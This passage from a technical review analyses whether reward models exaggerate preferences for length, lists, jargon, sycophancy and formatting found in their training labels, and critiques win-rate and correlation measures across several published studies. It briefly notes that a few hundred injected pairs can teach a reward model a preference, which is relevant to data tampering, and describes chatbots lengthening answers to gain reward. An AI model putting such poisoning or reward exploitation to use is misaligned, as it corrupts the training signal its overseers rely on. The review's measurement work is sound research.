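$$\sqrt{m}\,(2p - 1)$$

When 20% of pairs are mixed, the labels' correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.12, although the raters' preference for lists hasn't changed. Researchers usually build counterfactual sets so that every pair is mixed. A correlation from such a set therefore tends to be larger than one from ordinary training data, even with the same raters.

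Using raw margins instead of choices doesn't solve this. In the edited pairs, the faithful model's margin is always 0.14 times $\Delta f$, so it correlates perfectly with $\Delta f$. A correlation divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which includes the raters' unpredictability for labels but not for margins. The reward-model correlations Bharadwaj and colleagues report use binary choices, so comparing them with the human correlations requires the same caution.

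When a feature varies by degree, a model's choices also don't show how much the size of a difference mattered. If 100 extra words add 0.10 to the log-odds in the labels, a faithful model that responds only to length picks the longer response whether it has five extra words or 500.

### Comparing probabilities or simulated labels

The simplest remedy is to avoid thresholding and compare the label rates with the model's average probabilities, after rescaling the margins by the calibration slope if necessary. The faithful model then matches the labels on both kinds of pair.

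Alternatively, the analyst can simulate labels from the reward model by drawing a random choice for each pair, using the model's calibrated probability. The analyst then applies the same regression or correlation to the simulated choices as to the human ones. If each human label is the majority of three choices, the analyst draws three choices per pair and takes their majority, so the faithful model gets 55.4%, just as the raters would. Repeating the simulation many times averages out the randomness.

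Simulation is particularly useful for correlations and majority votes, which averaged probabilities can't reproduce directly. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of random draw on predicted race and ethnicity in voter records. The draws matched the average predicted frequencies of the groups but correctly classified only 77.6% of voters, compared with 84.4% when each voter was assigned the most probable category. This lower accuracy would be a problem for someone using the individual labels, but not when the draws serve only to estimate a rate.

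The same data show how to separate the effect of thresholding from errors in the model. In North Carolina, the number of voters labeled African-American was 28.2% below the self-reported number. Miscalibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this gap, and thresholding, which assigns each voter to the most probable category, accounted for the other 11.9. A reward model's excess win rate can be split the same way. The doubled model in the table has a win rate of 70% on the mixed pairs, 6.5 points above the rate in the labels. Its average probability is 68.9%, so 5.4 of those points come from inflated margins and 1.1 from thresholding.

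These methods depend on the calibration slope holding for the pairs under test. Analysts usually estimate the slope from ordinary pairs, where the two responses differ in many ways. Edited pairs tend to have smaller margins, and the relation between margins and choices may be different for them. Some individual human votes on the edited pairs would help check this. Majority labels alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't record how divided the raters were.

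### Where the measures came from

Research on image classification met the same problem earlier. Zhao and colleagues measured how often an activity appeared together with a man or a woman. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, their bias score is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images showing both. They calculated it from the training labels and again from the trained model's predictions, and averaged the increase over the combinations whose training score was above an equal split. The average increase for activities was 0.050. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%.

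Those predictions were the model's single best guess for each image. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) used the same collection of images and measured amplification in both a model's best guesses and its predicted probabilities. Amplification was 0.097 in the best guesses and 0.032 in the probabilities, about two thirds lower. After they adjusted the probabilities to bring that amplification to about zero (−0.005), the best guesses still had an amplification of 0.067.

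The remaining 0.032 could not come from thresholding. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the predicted probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted. The same effect in a reward model would inflate the margins. The two-thirds figure comes from one image model, so it shouldn't serve as a general correction for reward models.

*Directional Bias Amplification*, by Wang and Russakovsky, corrected another fault in the original measure. It gives the example of ovens in COCO, a collection of photographs. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the original measure treats ovens as associated with men. But men make up about 71% of the whole collection, so ovens are associated with women. The trained model put men with ovens even less often, which strengthened the association with women, yet the original measure recorded a 0.10 decrease in bias.

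The directional measure compares each combination with its base rate, the frequency expected if the attribute and the task were unrelated:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\to} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes, such as the two genders, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, such as recognising an oven. The indicator $y_{at}$ is 1 if $P(A_a{=}1, T_t{=}1) > P(A_a{=}1)P(T_t{=}1)$ in the data, and 0 otherwise. To measure how the attribute influences the predicted task,

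$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) - P(T_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1)$$

where $\hat T_t$ is the model's prediction. For the opposite direction, $\Delta_{at}$ uses the predicted attribute given the true task.

This measure still uses hard predictions, but Wang and Russakovsky choose the threshold so that the model predicts each category about as often as it occurs. With the default threshold, the model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, but only 71.2% contained one. Adjusting the threshold alone reduced amplification on the original measure from 0.040 to 0.001.

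The same adjustment doesn't work on edited pairs in which every margin is 0.14, because no threshold gives lists a 53.6% win rate. Their win rate is 100% if the threshold is below 0.14 and 0% if it is above.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) compared a model's predictions with the true labels of the same test images instead of with the training labels, so that differences between the training and test images weren't counted as amplification. It also found that default thresholds under-predict rare categories. A model trained only to recognise oval faces predicted the rarer answer 52% as often as it appeared in the labels. Attributes with high amplification, such as "pointy nose", also tended to be ones the model was uncertain about, where thresholding causes the most distortion.

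### Predictability and balanced data

Both co-occurrence measures have a blind spot when the labels are balanced. If half of the cooking images show women, there is no association to amplify, and the measures give zero whatever the model predicts. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose a measure based on predictability, called Directional Predictability Amplification. They train one small model to predict the true task from the attribute, and another to predict the main model's output from the same attribute. If the two reach accuracies of $\Psi^D$ and $\Psi^M$, then

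$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

Tokas and colleagues compared DPA with two co-occurrence measures on 6,156 COCO images, with equal numbers of men and women for each labelled object. As they hid more of the person, the model relied more on the background, including unlabelled objects such as ski poles, to guess gender. DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while both co-occurrence measures stayed at zero.

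Preference pairs are balanced when raters choose the list in half of the mixed pairs. On such data, a reward model that adds 0.5 for a list would score zero on the co-occurrence measures, even though the raters have no preference for lists.

### The measures applied to the running example

To apply the directional measure to the 1,000 mixed pairs, let the attribute be having a list and the task be winning the comparison. The list response won 63.5% of the labels and 70% of the faithful model's choices, so $\Delta$ is 0.065. For the response without a list, $\Delta$ is −0.065. Having a list is positively associated with winning and lacking one is negatively associated with it, so both terms contribute +0.065 and the average is 0.065. Replacing the model's choices with its probabilities makes the average zero. The opposite direction has no meaning here, because a reward model doesn't predict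 whether a response contains a list.

The original measure also gives 0.065. The two measures agree because each mixed pair contains exactly one list, which fixes the base rate at 50%. They can disagree if the analyst adds other pairs. For example, suppose raters choose the list in only 400 of 1,000 mixed pairs, and the analyst adds 1,000 pairs in which both responses have lists. Lists then appear in 75% of all responses but only 70% of winning ones, so the raters disfavor lists even though 70% looks like a preference for them. If a reward model picks the list in only 300 of the mixed pairs, the original measure gives −0.05, a reduction in bias. The directional measure gives +0.067, because the model picks lists even less often than the raters did.

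DPA is positive even for the faithful model. Guessing that the response with the list is preferred is right for 63.5% of the labels and 70% of the model's choices, so the formula gives 0.049. But Tokas and colleagues also flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model. The faithful model agrees with 78.5% of the labels, so 21.5% would be flipped, which lowers the list's rate in the labels to 57.7% and raises DPA to 0.096. Flipping makes sense when the original labels are certainly correct, as they are assumed to be in image classification. Preference labels are already noisy, and the extra noise increases the false amplification.

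| Measure | Predictions used | Result on balanced labels | Faithful model, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence, Zhao and colleagues | Best guess | Always zero | 0.065 |
| Co-occurrence, Jia and colleagues | Probabilities | Always zero | 0 |
| *Directional Bias Amplification* | Best guess, with adjusted threshold | Zero | 0.065 (threshold at zero margin) |
| DPA, Tokas and colleagues | Best guess | Can detect a new preference | 0.096 |

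DPA also ignores the sign of a preference. If the reward model rejected the list in 70% of pairs, the list would predict the model's choices just as well as before and DPA would again be positive, so an analyst could mistake a reversal for amplification.

### When the win rate is the right measure

Only the ranking matters in best-of-N selection, where a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each prompt has two equally accurate answers, one with a list and one without. The faithful model will always score the list higher, so users will see only lists, even though raters would have chosen the list just 53.6% of the time. The same would happen if the list effect were 0.01 instead of 0.14.

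The list effect can also make no practical difference. In the 1,000 mixed pairs, the accuracy effect of 1.24 always outweighs the list effect of 0.14. The faithful model would make the same choices without the list effect, and its 70% win rate comes entirely from accuracy. To predict what selection will do, the analyst needs the win rate on responses like those the chatbot generates.

The direction of a small preference also matters in training. Under the assumptions of Shapira and colleagues, the sign of the mixed-pair bias statistic determines which way the chatbot shifts, and a win rate indicates that sign only roughly.

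It therefore makes sense to report the win rate next to the label effect and the model effect. For the faithful model, both effects would be 0.14 for lists, and the win rate would be 100% on otherwise equal responses. A developer who reads only the win rate might try to retrain the reward model, even though the lists come from always selecting the top-scoring response.

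## What have direct comparisons of labels and reward models found?

An ideal test would measure a feature's effect on a reward model's scores and on the labels that trained the model, using the same pairs. No published comparison fully meets this standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues address the question most directly, and conclude that reward models rely too heavily on features that their training data favour only slightly. Whether their figures support this depends a good deal on which human judgements serve as the benchmark.

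### Five features, 100 pairs each

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose 100 prompts for each of their five features. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions in which the user states an opinion, and for vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each prompt, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. As in RATE, they compared the two rewritten versions.

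Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The judges were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom for four features, and three of the researchers for vagueness, which needed specialist knowledge. Removing ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per feature with a clear majority.

They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. Their "skew" is how often the reward models scored the version with the feature higher. The table also gives miscalibration, which is how often the models disagreed with the majority of judges.

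| Feature | Majority of judges chose it | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | under 25% | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less than the judges | 40.6% |

(The human rate for vagueness and the miscalibration for length are inferred from the averages across features.)

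Miscalibration is not a measure of bias towards a feature. Two raters who each pick the sycophantic version half of the time, independently of each other, will disagree on 50% of pairs although neither favours sycophancy more than the other. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement on

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.485$$

or 48.5% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the judges slightly more often than that. So on jargon they not only chose the feature more often than people did, but also showed no sign of recognising the pairs where people liked it.

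### Which models the figures describe

The paper reports an average miscalibration of 39.4% for the four reward models and sycophancy rates of 75% to 85% for three commercial language models used as judges. The judges were not trained on the Skywork labels as reward models, so their preferences are not evidence that training on those labels amplifies anything.

The best-known figures are the correlations between a feature and the choice, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model across the five features. In the abstract of the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the +0.36 to "a strong reward model", whereas the win rates in the table are averages over four reward models. Those win rates average about 60% across the five features, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2 if each feature were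 simply present or absent. The gap between 0.2 and 0.36 may come from the choice of model or from the way the features were measured, but the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined as if they described the same thing.

### The threefold difference

Bharadwaj and colleagues write that the features are nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. This compares the sizes of two correlations, 0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people, and ignores their signs. On average, people slightly disliked the features and the reward model liked them, which is closer to a reversal than to an amplification. A reward model that amplified people's preferences threefold would have a correlation of −0.36.

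The average also combines features that people like with features they dislike. For a yes-or-no feature, the formula $2p - 1$ converts the judges' rates into correlations, which are about +0.79 for structure and −0.58 for jargon. The average of −0.12 is far from both, and adding another feature that people like could have made it positive.

Even with matching signs, the ratio would not measure amplification, because the model's choices are thresholded.

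The human correlation of −0.12 also comes from the new judges, not from the labels that trained the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for the training labels, using 2,500 pairs. The two correlations were close for length, vagueness and sycophancy, but the new judges' correlation was higher for structure and lower for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that editing isolates a feature and makes it more noticeable, whereas in ordinary pairs it is mixed with other differences.

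### Structure and jargon against two benchmarks

For structure and jargon, the paper also reports how often the training labels chose the response with the feature when only one response had it. These rates allow a comparison with both benchmarks:

| Feature | Training labels | Majority of new judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | about 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |

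The reward models appear to amplify structure strongly when compared with the training labels, with a difference of 24 points, but show no difference from the new judges. The pattern reverses for jargon, which the reward models chose more than twice as often as the judges did but less often than in the training labels. An analyst who used only one of the two benchmarks would attribute the problem to the wrong feature.

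Neither row shows whether the reward models amplify their training labels. The 65.5% for structure corresponds to a marginal label effect of 0.64. A reward model whose margins averaged 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.51, would score the list higher in 89.5% of edited pairs, as the real models did. A model with twice that mean and standard deviation would give the same percentage, even though its average margin would be double the label effect.

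The label effect is uncertain as well. The 65.5% is a raw rate, and responses with lists may also have been better in other ways. Some users had asked for a list. GPT-4o recorded this when it labelled the training pairs, so one could estimate the effect separately for prompts that did and didn't ask for one. For jargon, the rate is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs were mixed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 59%.

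Human raters also probably did not make every label in the Skywork collection, whose sources include HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. OffsetBias was designed to counteract known biases of automatic evaluators, so its labels partly reflect how its pairs were built. A difference between the 65.5% and the new judges' choices is therefore not evidence that human taste has changed.

### How firm are the new judgements?

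The 89.5% for structure is a rate of majorities, whereas individual judges were less united. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For structure it was 80.7%. If agreement was similar whichever version won, the share of individual votes for the structured version was about

$$0.895 \times 0.807 + 0.105 \times 0.193 \approx 0.74$$

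The same calculation gives about 43% for length and 34% for jargon. It counts every dissenting vote as a vote for the other version, although some were probably ties. The new judges' preference for structure was somewhat stronger than the preference in the training labels (74% against 65.5%), but much of the apparent gap between 89.5% and 65.5% comes from taking majority votes.

For length and sycophancy, the agreement rates were only 71.9% and 74.1%, below the 75% that three people tossing coins would average. Even a good reward model will often disagree with a nearly random majority, so the 40.6% miscalibration for sycophancy is weak evidence against the reward models.

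Thresholding probably doesn't explain the difference for length. If around 43% of votes go to the longer version of a typical pair, a reward model faithful to these judges would choose the shorter version most of the time, so its win rate for length would be below the judges' 33.7%. As we saw earlier, a faithful model can end up on the other side of 50% from the judges when pairs differ strongly, but only if the judges nearly all agree on many pairs. The agreement rate implies that only about 16% of the length pairs had a unanimous vote. The difference of 26 points is also much larger than the sampling error, which is about 10 points either way for the human rate.

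Samples of this size are less adequate for measuring small changes. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on counterexamples, miscalibration rose for structure (95% confidence interval −5.4 to +14.9 points) and sycophancy (−11.0 to +18.7). Both intervals include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. The reductions for jargon and vagueness are clearer because their intervals exclude zero.

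### Problems with the edits

In the paper's printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is organized under headings such as objectives, data and applications, while the specific answer is continuous prose. GPT-4o seems to have changed the structure along with the vagueness. Reward models that reward structure might then score the vague version higher because of its headings. This is only one example, but counting headings and list items in all 100 pairs would show how often the structure differs in this way.

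In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure is word for word the one for removing sycophancy, and doesn't mention lists or formatting. This is probably a copying error. But if GPT-4o really received that instruction, many of the "unstructured" versions would have kept their lists, and the 89.5% would need another explanation. The structure pairs are worth checking before reuse.

### What survives

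Three of the five findings hold when the reward models are compared with the new judges. The reward models favoured length, jargon and vagueness more than the judges did, by margins too large to be explained by sampling error. The vagueness result is the least secure of the three, because vagueness may be confounded with structure and because the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The reward models chose structured and sycophantic responses about as often as the judges did.

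None of the five establishes amplification of the training labels. For jargon, the available rates slightly suggest the opposite. For length and vagueness, the training labels had correlations close to those of the new judges, who disliked both features. If the training labels also disfavored them, the reward models either reversed that preference or acquired a new one from another source, such as the base model. That would be a more serious failure than amplification and would need a different explanation. It remains a conjecture until someone estimates the label effects with other properties held fixed, which is possible because the reward models, training data and edited pairs are public.

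### Length in earlier reward models

Researchers had suspected earlier that reward models exaggerate length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three data sets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses but was instructed to make one less helpful, and the other is labeled as preferred.

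For the labels, they measured how often the preferred response was the longer one. For the reward models, they generated eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, which avoids pooling responses to different prompts.

| Data set | Longer response preferred | Log-odds | Correlation of reward with length | Correlation after balancing the labels |
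|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

A feature's correlation with reward scores can be high even when its effect is tiny, so a correlation of 0.72 next to a preference of 55.7% does not by itself show amplification.

The correlation also depends on how much else the reward model has learned. WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its labels but the strongest correlation. Its reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, while always choosing the longer response would predict 55.7%. Because so little else affected the scores, even a modest length effect would dominate them.

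The last column is more informative. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for each size of length gap, the longer response won as often as it lost, which brings the marginal label effect to about zero. The correlation almost disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, so those reward models had apparently learned their preference for length from the imbalance in the labels. It hardly changed on RLCD, where the reward model still favoured longer responses although its labels, taken as a whole, no longer did.

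The reward model may have learned a preference for length that the labels don't contain. Length could also be confounded with content, because the reward model scored newly generated responses, and the longer ones may have included more of the content that made responses helpful in RLCD. The reward model would then be rewarding that content rather than length. Editing the responses to change only their length would help distinguish these explanations.

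Another of their interventions added pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response taken from a different prompt. The correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, and accuracy rose slightly. This doesn't show that the same labels can produce different length effects, because the added pairs also changed the length effect in the labels. The winner in each added pair was a response that raters had originally rejected, and the loser was one that raters had preferred for its own prompt. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so the added pairs favour shorter responses.

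Singhal and colleagues made one comparison on identical pairs. They averaged the reward model's margin for each training pair over several passes through the data, then grouped the pairs by that average. In the groups where the model strongly favoured either the correct or the wrong response, the favoured response was usually the longer one.

This is good evidence that large margins follow length, but a faithful reward model could show the same pattern. If it could detect only length, all of its errors would be pairs where raters preferred the shorter response. Comparing the numbers of correct and incorrect pairs at a given margin tests for excess. Among pairs where the margin favours the longer response by 1 point, a faithful reward model should be right about 2.7 times as often as it is wrong. If a model is right only 1.5 times as often, its margins in favour of length are too large. The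 comparison would work best on held-out pairs.

The paper's most striking results come from the next stage, when a chatbot is trained against the reward model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during this training. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the gain in reward was only 2% of the total gain. These results show how much training can lengthen a chatbot's answers when length is an easy source of reward, but they don't show that the reward model gave length more weight than its labels did.

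### Formatting preferences

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared labels and reward models on formatting and tone. They counted how often features such as links and exclamation marks appear in the labels' preferred and rejected responses. To test the reward models, they removed a feature from responses that had it and measured the win rate of the original over the edited version, using 200 pairs per feature.

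Two of the models, FsfairX and Zephyr, come with statistics on their own training data. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI labels. Zephyr is a chatbot trained directly on UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT-4. Because Zephyr has no separate reward model, Zhang and colleagues used the change in the log-probability of a response during training as its reward.

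| Model and feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| FsfairX, affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| FsfairX, exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, links | 3.17% | 2.32% | 58% |
| Zephyr, affirmative opening | 10.94% | 11.73% | 21% |
| Zephyr, exclamation marks | 22.50% | 23.96% | 72% |

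The model leans in the same direction as its training labels in every row but the last of the six. In that row, exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected responses, yet Zephyr strongly favoured them. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preferences as consistent with its training data, which is true for links but not for exclamation marks. The preference for exclamation marks may not have come from the labels, but confounding could also explain the mismatch if the rejected responses came more often from weaker chatbots that also used more exclamation marks.

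The difference in shares can't be compared directly with the win rate to measure amplification. For FsfairX, the labels differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the win rate for links is 64.5%. But the difference in shares is small because most pairs contain no links. The relevant figure is how often the labels favor the response with links when only one response has them, and the shares don't determine it. If no pair had links in both responses, this rate would be 2.15/(2.15 + 1.89), or 53.2%. If 1% of pairs did, it would be 1.15/(1.15 + 0.89), or 56.4%. A further problem is that the figure for the reward model is again a win rate.

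Zhang and colleagues use a different standard, under which an unbiased reward model should choose each version about 50% of the time. This standard would be right if formatting should never matter, but a reward model that accurately reproduced a slight preference in its labels would fail it.

The paper also reports human users' choices in Chatbot Arena, where exclamation marks appear in 18.52% of preferred responses and 15.77% of rejected ones. FsfairX's preference is the opposite of these users' but in the same direction as its own training labels. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's formatting preferences tend to be stronger than people's, but the two sets of statistics come from different collections of responses. In the GPT-4 collection, every response was compared with one from GPT-4, so an apparent difference between the judges could come from a difference between the responses.

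### How people and reward models weigh principles

The features discussed so far are properties of style, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies principles such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. Its design has an advantage over those of the other studies because it compares human labels and reward models on the same natural pairs, and some of the reward models were trained on labels from the same collection.

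One study used the test portions of two data sets, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21 principles from an earlier project that had asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which, if either, adhered better to each principle. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In those pairs, the human label and the reward model's choice each agree with one principle and conflict with another.

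From these conflicts they estimated a priority weight $w$ for each principle, such that

$$P(\text{choice sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. A difference in weights is therefore a log-odds, and the human weights are a kind of label effect. The human weights aren't adjusted for accuracy, style, or other principles relevant to the same pair.

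Buyl and colleagues then compared the ranking of principles for people with the ranking for each reward model. They measured the share of pairs of principles that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings. This share is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and about 50% for unrelated ones.

| Ranking compared with the human one | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the data set | 14.3% | 15.9% |
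| Mistral-7B reward model, trained on the data set | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the data set | 28.4% | 36.3% |

The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so 14.3% means that about 30 pairs are in a different order, which is fairly close. On PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators also marked which response was more helpful, and the ranking from those labels differed from the general preference ranking by 25.6%. The two reward models trained on the data were therefore closer to the general human ranking than the human helpfulness ranking was. The most downloaded models were further away, but their developers had also trained them on other data, so these labels are not a full benchmark for them.

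Some of the remaining difference must be noise. The standard errors are around 4 to 6 points, and some principles rarely conflict, so a second sample of human labels would also give a somewhat different ranking. The distance between the two human rankings would be the natural baseline, and noise could account for a reward model's difference of that size. There are individual exceptions, such as the Mistral reward model giving respect for non-Western views much lower priority than people did.

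However, a ranking reveals amplification only when the amplification changes the order. If a reward model tripled the weight difference between every two principles, its ranking would still match the human one perfectly. Comparing the weights wouldn't work either, because Buyl and colleagues treat whichever response the reward model scores higher as its choice, no matter how small the margin. A faithful reward model might therefore always side with a principle that raters favour only 60% of the time, which would make its estimated weight difference infinite instead of 0.41.

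Another of their results looks like thresholding. When every principle that distinguished between the two responses favoured the same one, the human labels in HH-RLHF went against that response 28.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% to 22.9% for the three reward models. In log-odds, the human labels favour the agreed response by 0.90 and the reward models by 1.21 to 1.32. A faithful reward model would show the same kind of difference, so this result isn't evidence by itself that the reward models amplify respect for the principles.

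A much better test could use the same data, replacing each choice with the reward model's predicted probability and then fitting the same weights. This would put the human and model weights for 21 features on one scale. GPT-4o's judgements of the principles would still limit the result, because if it misreads a principle, both weights for that principle would be inaccurate.

The table collects the comparisons, with percentages as choice rates unless it states otherwise.

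| Study | Feature | Label effect | Model effect | What the design permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Structure | 65.5% in training labels; about 89.5% of new majorities | 89.5% of edited pairs | Match with new judges; undecided for training labels |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Jargon | 54.4% in training labels; 20.9% of new majorities | 47.5% of edited pairs | Departure from new judges; no sign of amplified labels |
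| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length | 33.7% of new majorities | 60.1% of edited pairs | Departure from new judges, in the opposite direction |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Vagueness | Under 25% of new majorities | About 61% of edited pairs | As for length, with possible confounding by structure |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Sycophancy | About 50% of new majorities | Slightly below the human rate | No excess over new judges |
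| Singhal and colleagues | Length | 55.7% to 63.1% in training labels | Correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 | Strong association with length; sizes not comparable |
| Singhal and colleagues | Length, balanced RLCD | About 50% by construction | Correlation of 0.62 | Possible preference absent from the labels; confounding not excluded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Links, FsfairX | In 2.15% of preferred and 1.89% of rejected responses | 64.5% of edited pairs | Same direction; sizes not comparable |
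| Zhang and colleagues | Exclamation marks, Zephyr | In 22.50% of preferred and 23.96% of rejected responses | 72% of edited pairs | Opposite direction; confounding not excluded |
| Buyl and colleagues | 21 principles | Ranking from human choices | 14% to 21% of principle pairs in a different order, for models trained on the data | Order of priorities, not their strength |

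## What happens when the strength of the feature in the labels is known?

The label effect is uncertain in the published comparisons because natural pairs differ in many ways at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating labels with a simulated rater that chooses between responses by a known rule. The rule fixes the label effect, so they only need to measure the model effect.

### Setting the label effect

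The researcher can keep ordinary pairs of responses and replace their labels. For each pair, a program calculates

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(b\,\Delta\text{list} + g\,\Delta\text{accuracy})$$

and draws the label at random with that probability. Here $b$ is the conditional label effect of a list and $g$ is that of accuracy. The researcher trains separate reward models on labels with different values of $b$, measures how much each model rewards a list, and plots the result against $b$. Faithful reward models fall on the diagonal, where the two effects are equal. If $b$ is positive, a point above the diagonal means amplification.

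The shape of the plot gives a hint about the cause, as these invented results show:

| Label effect | Faithful model | Model that doubles the effect | Model that adds a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

At a label effect of 0.3, both unfaithful models would give 0.6, one by doubling the effect and the other by adding 0.3, so an experiment at only that strength can't distinguish them. A run with no label effect can, because the doubling model would give 0 while the other would still give 0.3, perhaps due to a preference in its base model.

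Researchers should keep the accuracy effect $g$ the same in every run, as a reference for distinguishing uniform inflation from selective amplification. They also need several runs with different random seeds at each strength, because the order of the pairs and the starting values of the scoring layer can change the result. They should measure the effects on held-out pairs, as they do for the calibration slope.

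The simulated rater's choices have to be partly random. If the rater always picks the response with the higher total, even the smallest advantage has infinite log-odds, and no reward model can amplify an infinite effect. The synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) has the kind of adjustable bias that the design needs. True quality is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased teacher adds an error of a chosen size to the weights. But the teacher labels pairs without any randomness, so the size of its error doesn't correspond to a finite label effect.

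### How less than 1% of the data can set a preference

Another approach is to add pairs that differ only in the feature. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those containing the format they wanted to study. They added pairs in which a response with the format always beat the same response without it. They then trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each mixture and measured how often it scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs.

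| Injected pairs | Share of the original data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

It may look as if the reward model turned a tiny bias into a large one. But the label effect depends only on the mixed pairs, so the size of the whole data set is the wrong comparison. Suppose a data set of 100,000 pairs includes 1,000 injected pairs in which the list always wins, and that raters choose the list half of the time in all other mixed pairs:

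| Other mixed pairs | List wins | Rate | Marginal label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | Infinite |
| 200 | 1,100 of 1,200 | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 of 3,000 | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 11,000 of 21,000 | 52.4% | 0.10 |

The injected pairs make up 1% of the data in every row, yet the label effect ranges from 0.10 to infinity. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues corresponds to the first row, because they deleted the other pairs with the format. Their labels favoured lists 100% of the time, so a reward model that prefers lists in 77.5% of test pairs has not exceeded its labels. The experiment shows how few examples can teach a reward model a preference, which matters for data tampering, but it can't detect amplification.

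Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of injected data but not the strength of the preference in it. The list version won every injected pair, so their table shows how quickly the model learns a unanimous preference. They could have varied the strength by letting the list version win 60%, 70% or 80% of the injected pairs, which would give label effects of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39.

Their results still suggest that reward models learn some features more readily than others. With about 500 injected pairs, the win rate was higher for bold text than for lists, although the labels were equally one-sided. With about 100 pairs, it was higher for lists. When Zhang and colleagues injected both formats at once, they had to use more list pairs because bold text otherwise tended to dominate.

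The 57.5% for bold text with no injected pairs is the closest result here to a zero-effect control. Zhang and colleagues consider it a significant bias, but the sampling error for 200 pairs is about 7 points either way, so the result is only just distinguishable from 50%.

### When the feature accompanies the better response

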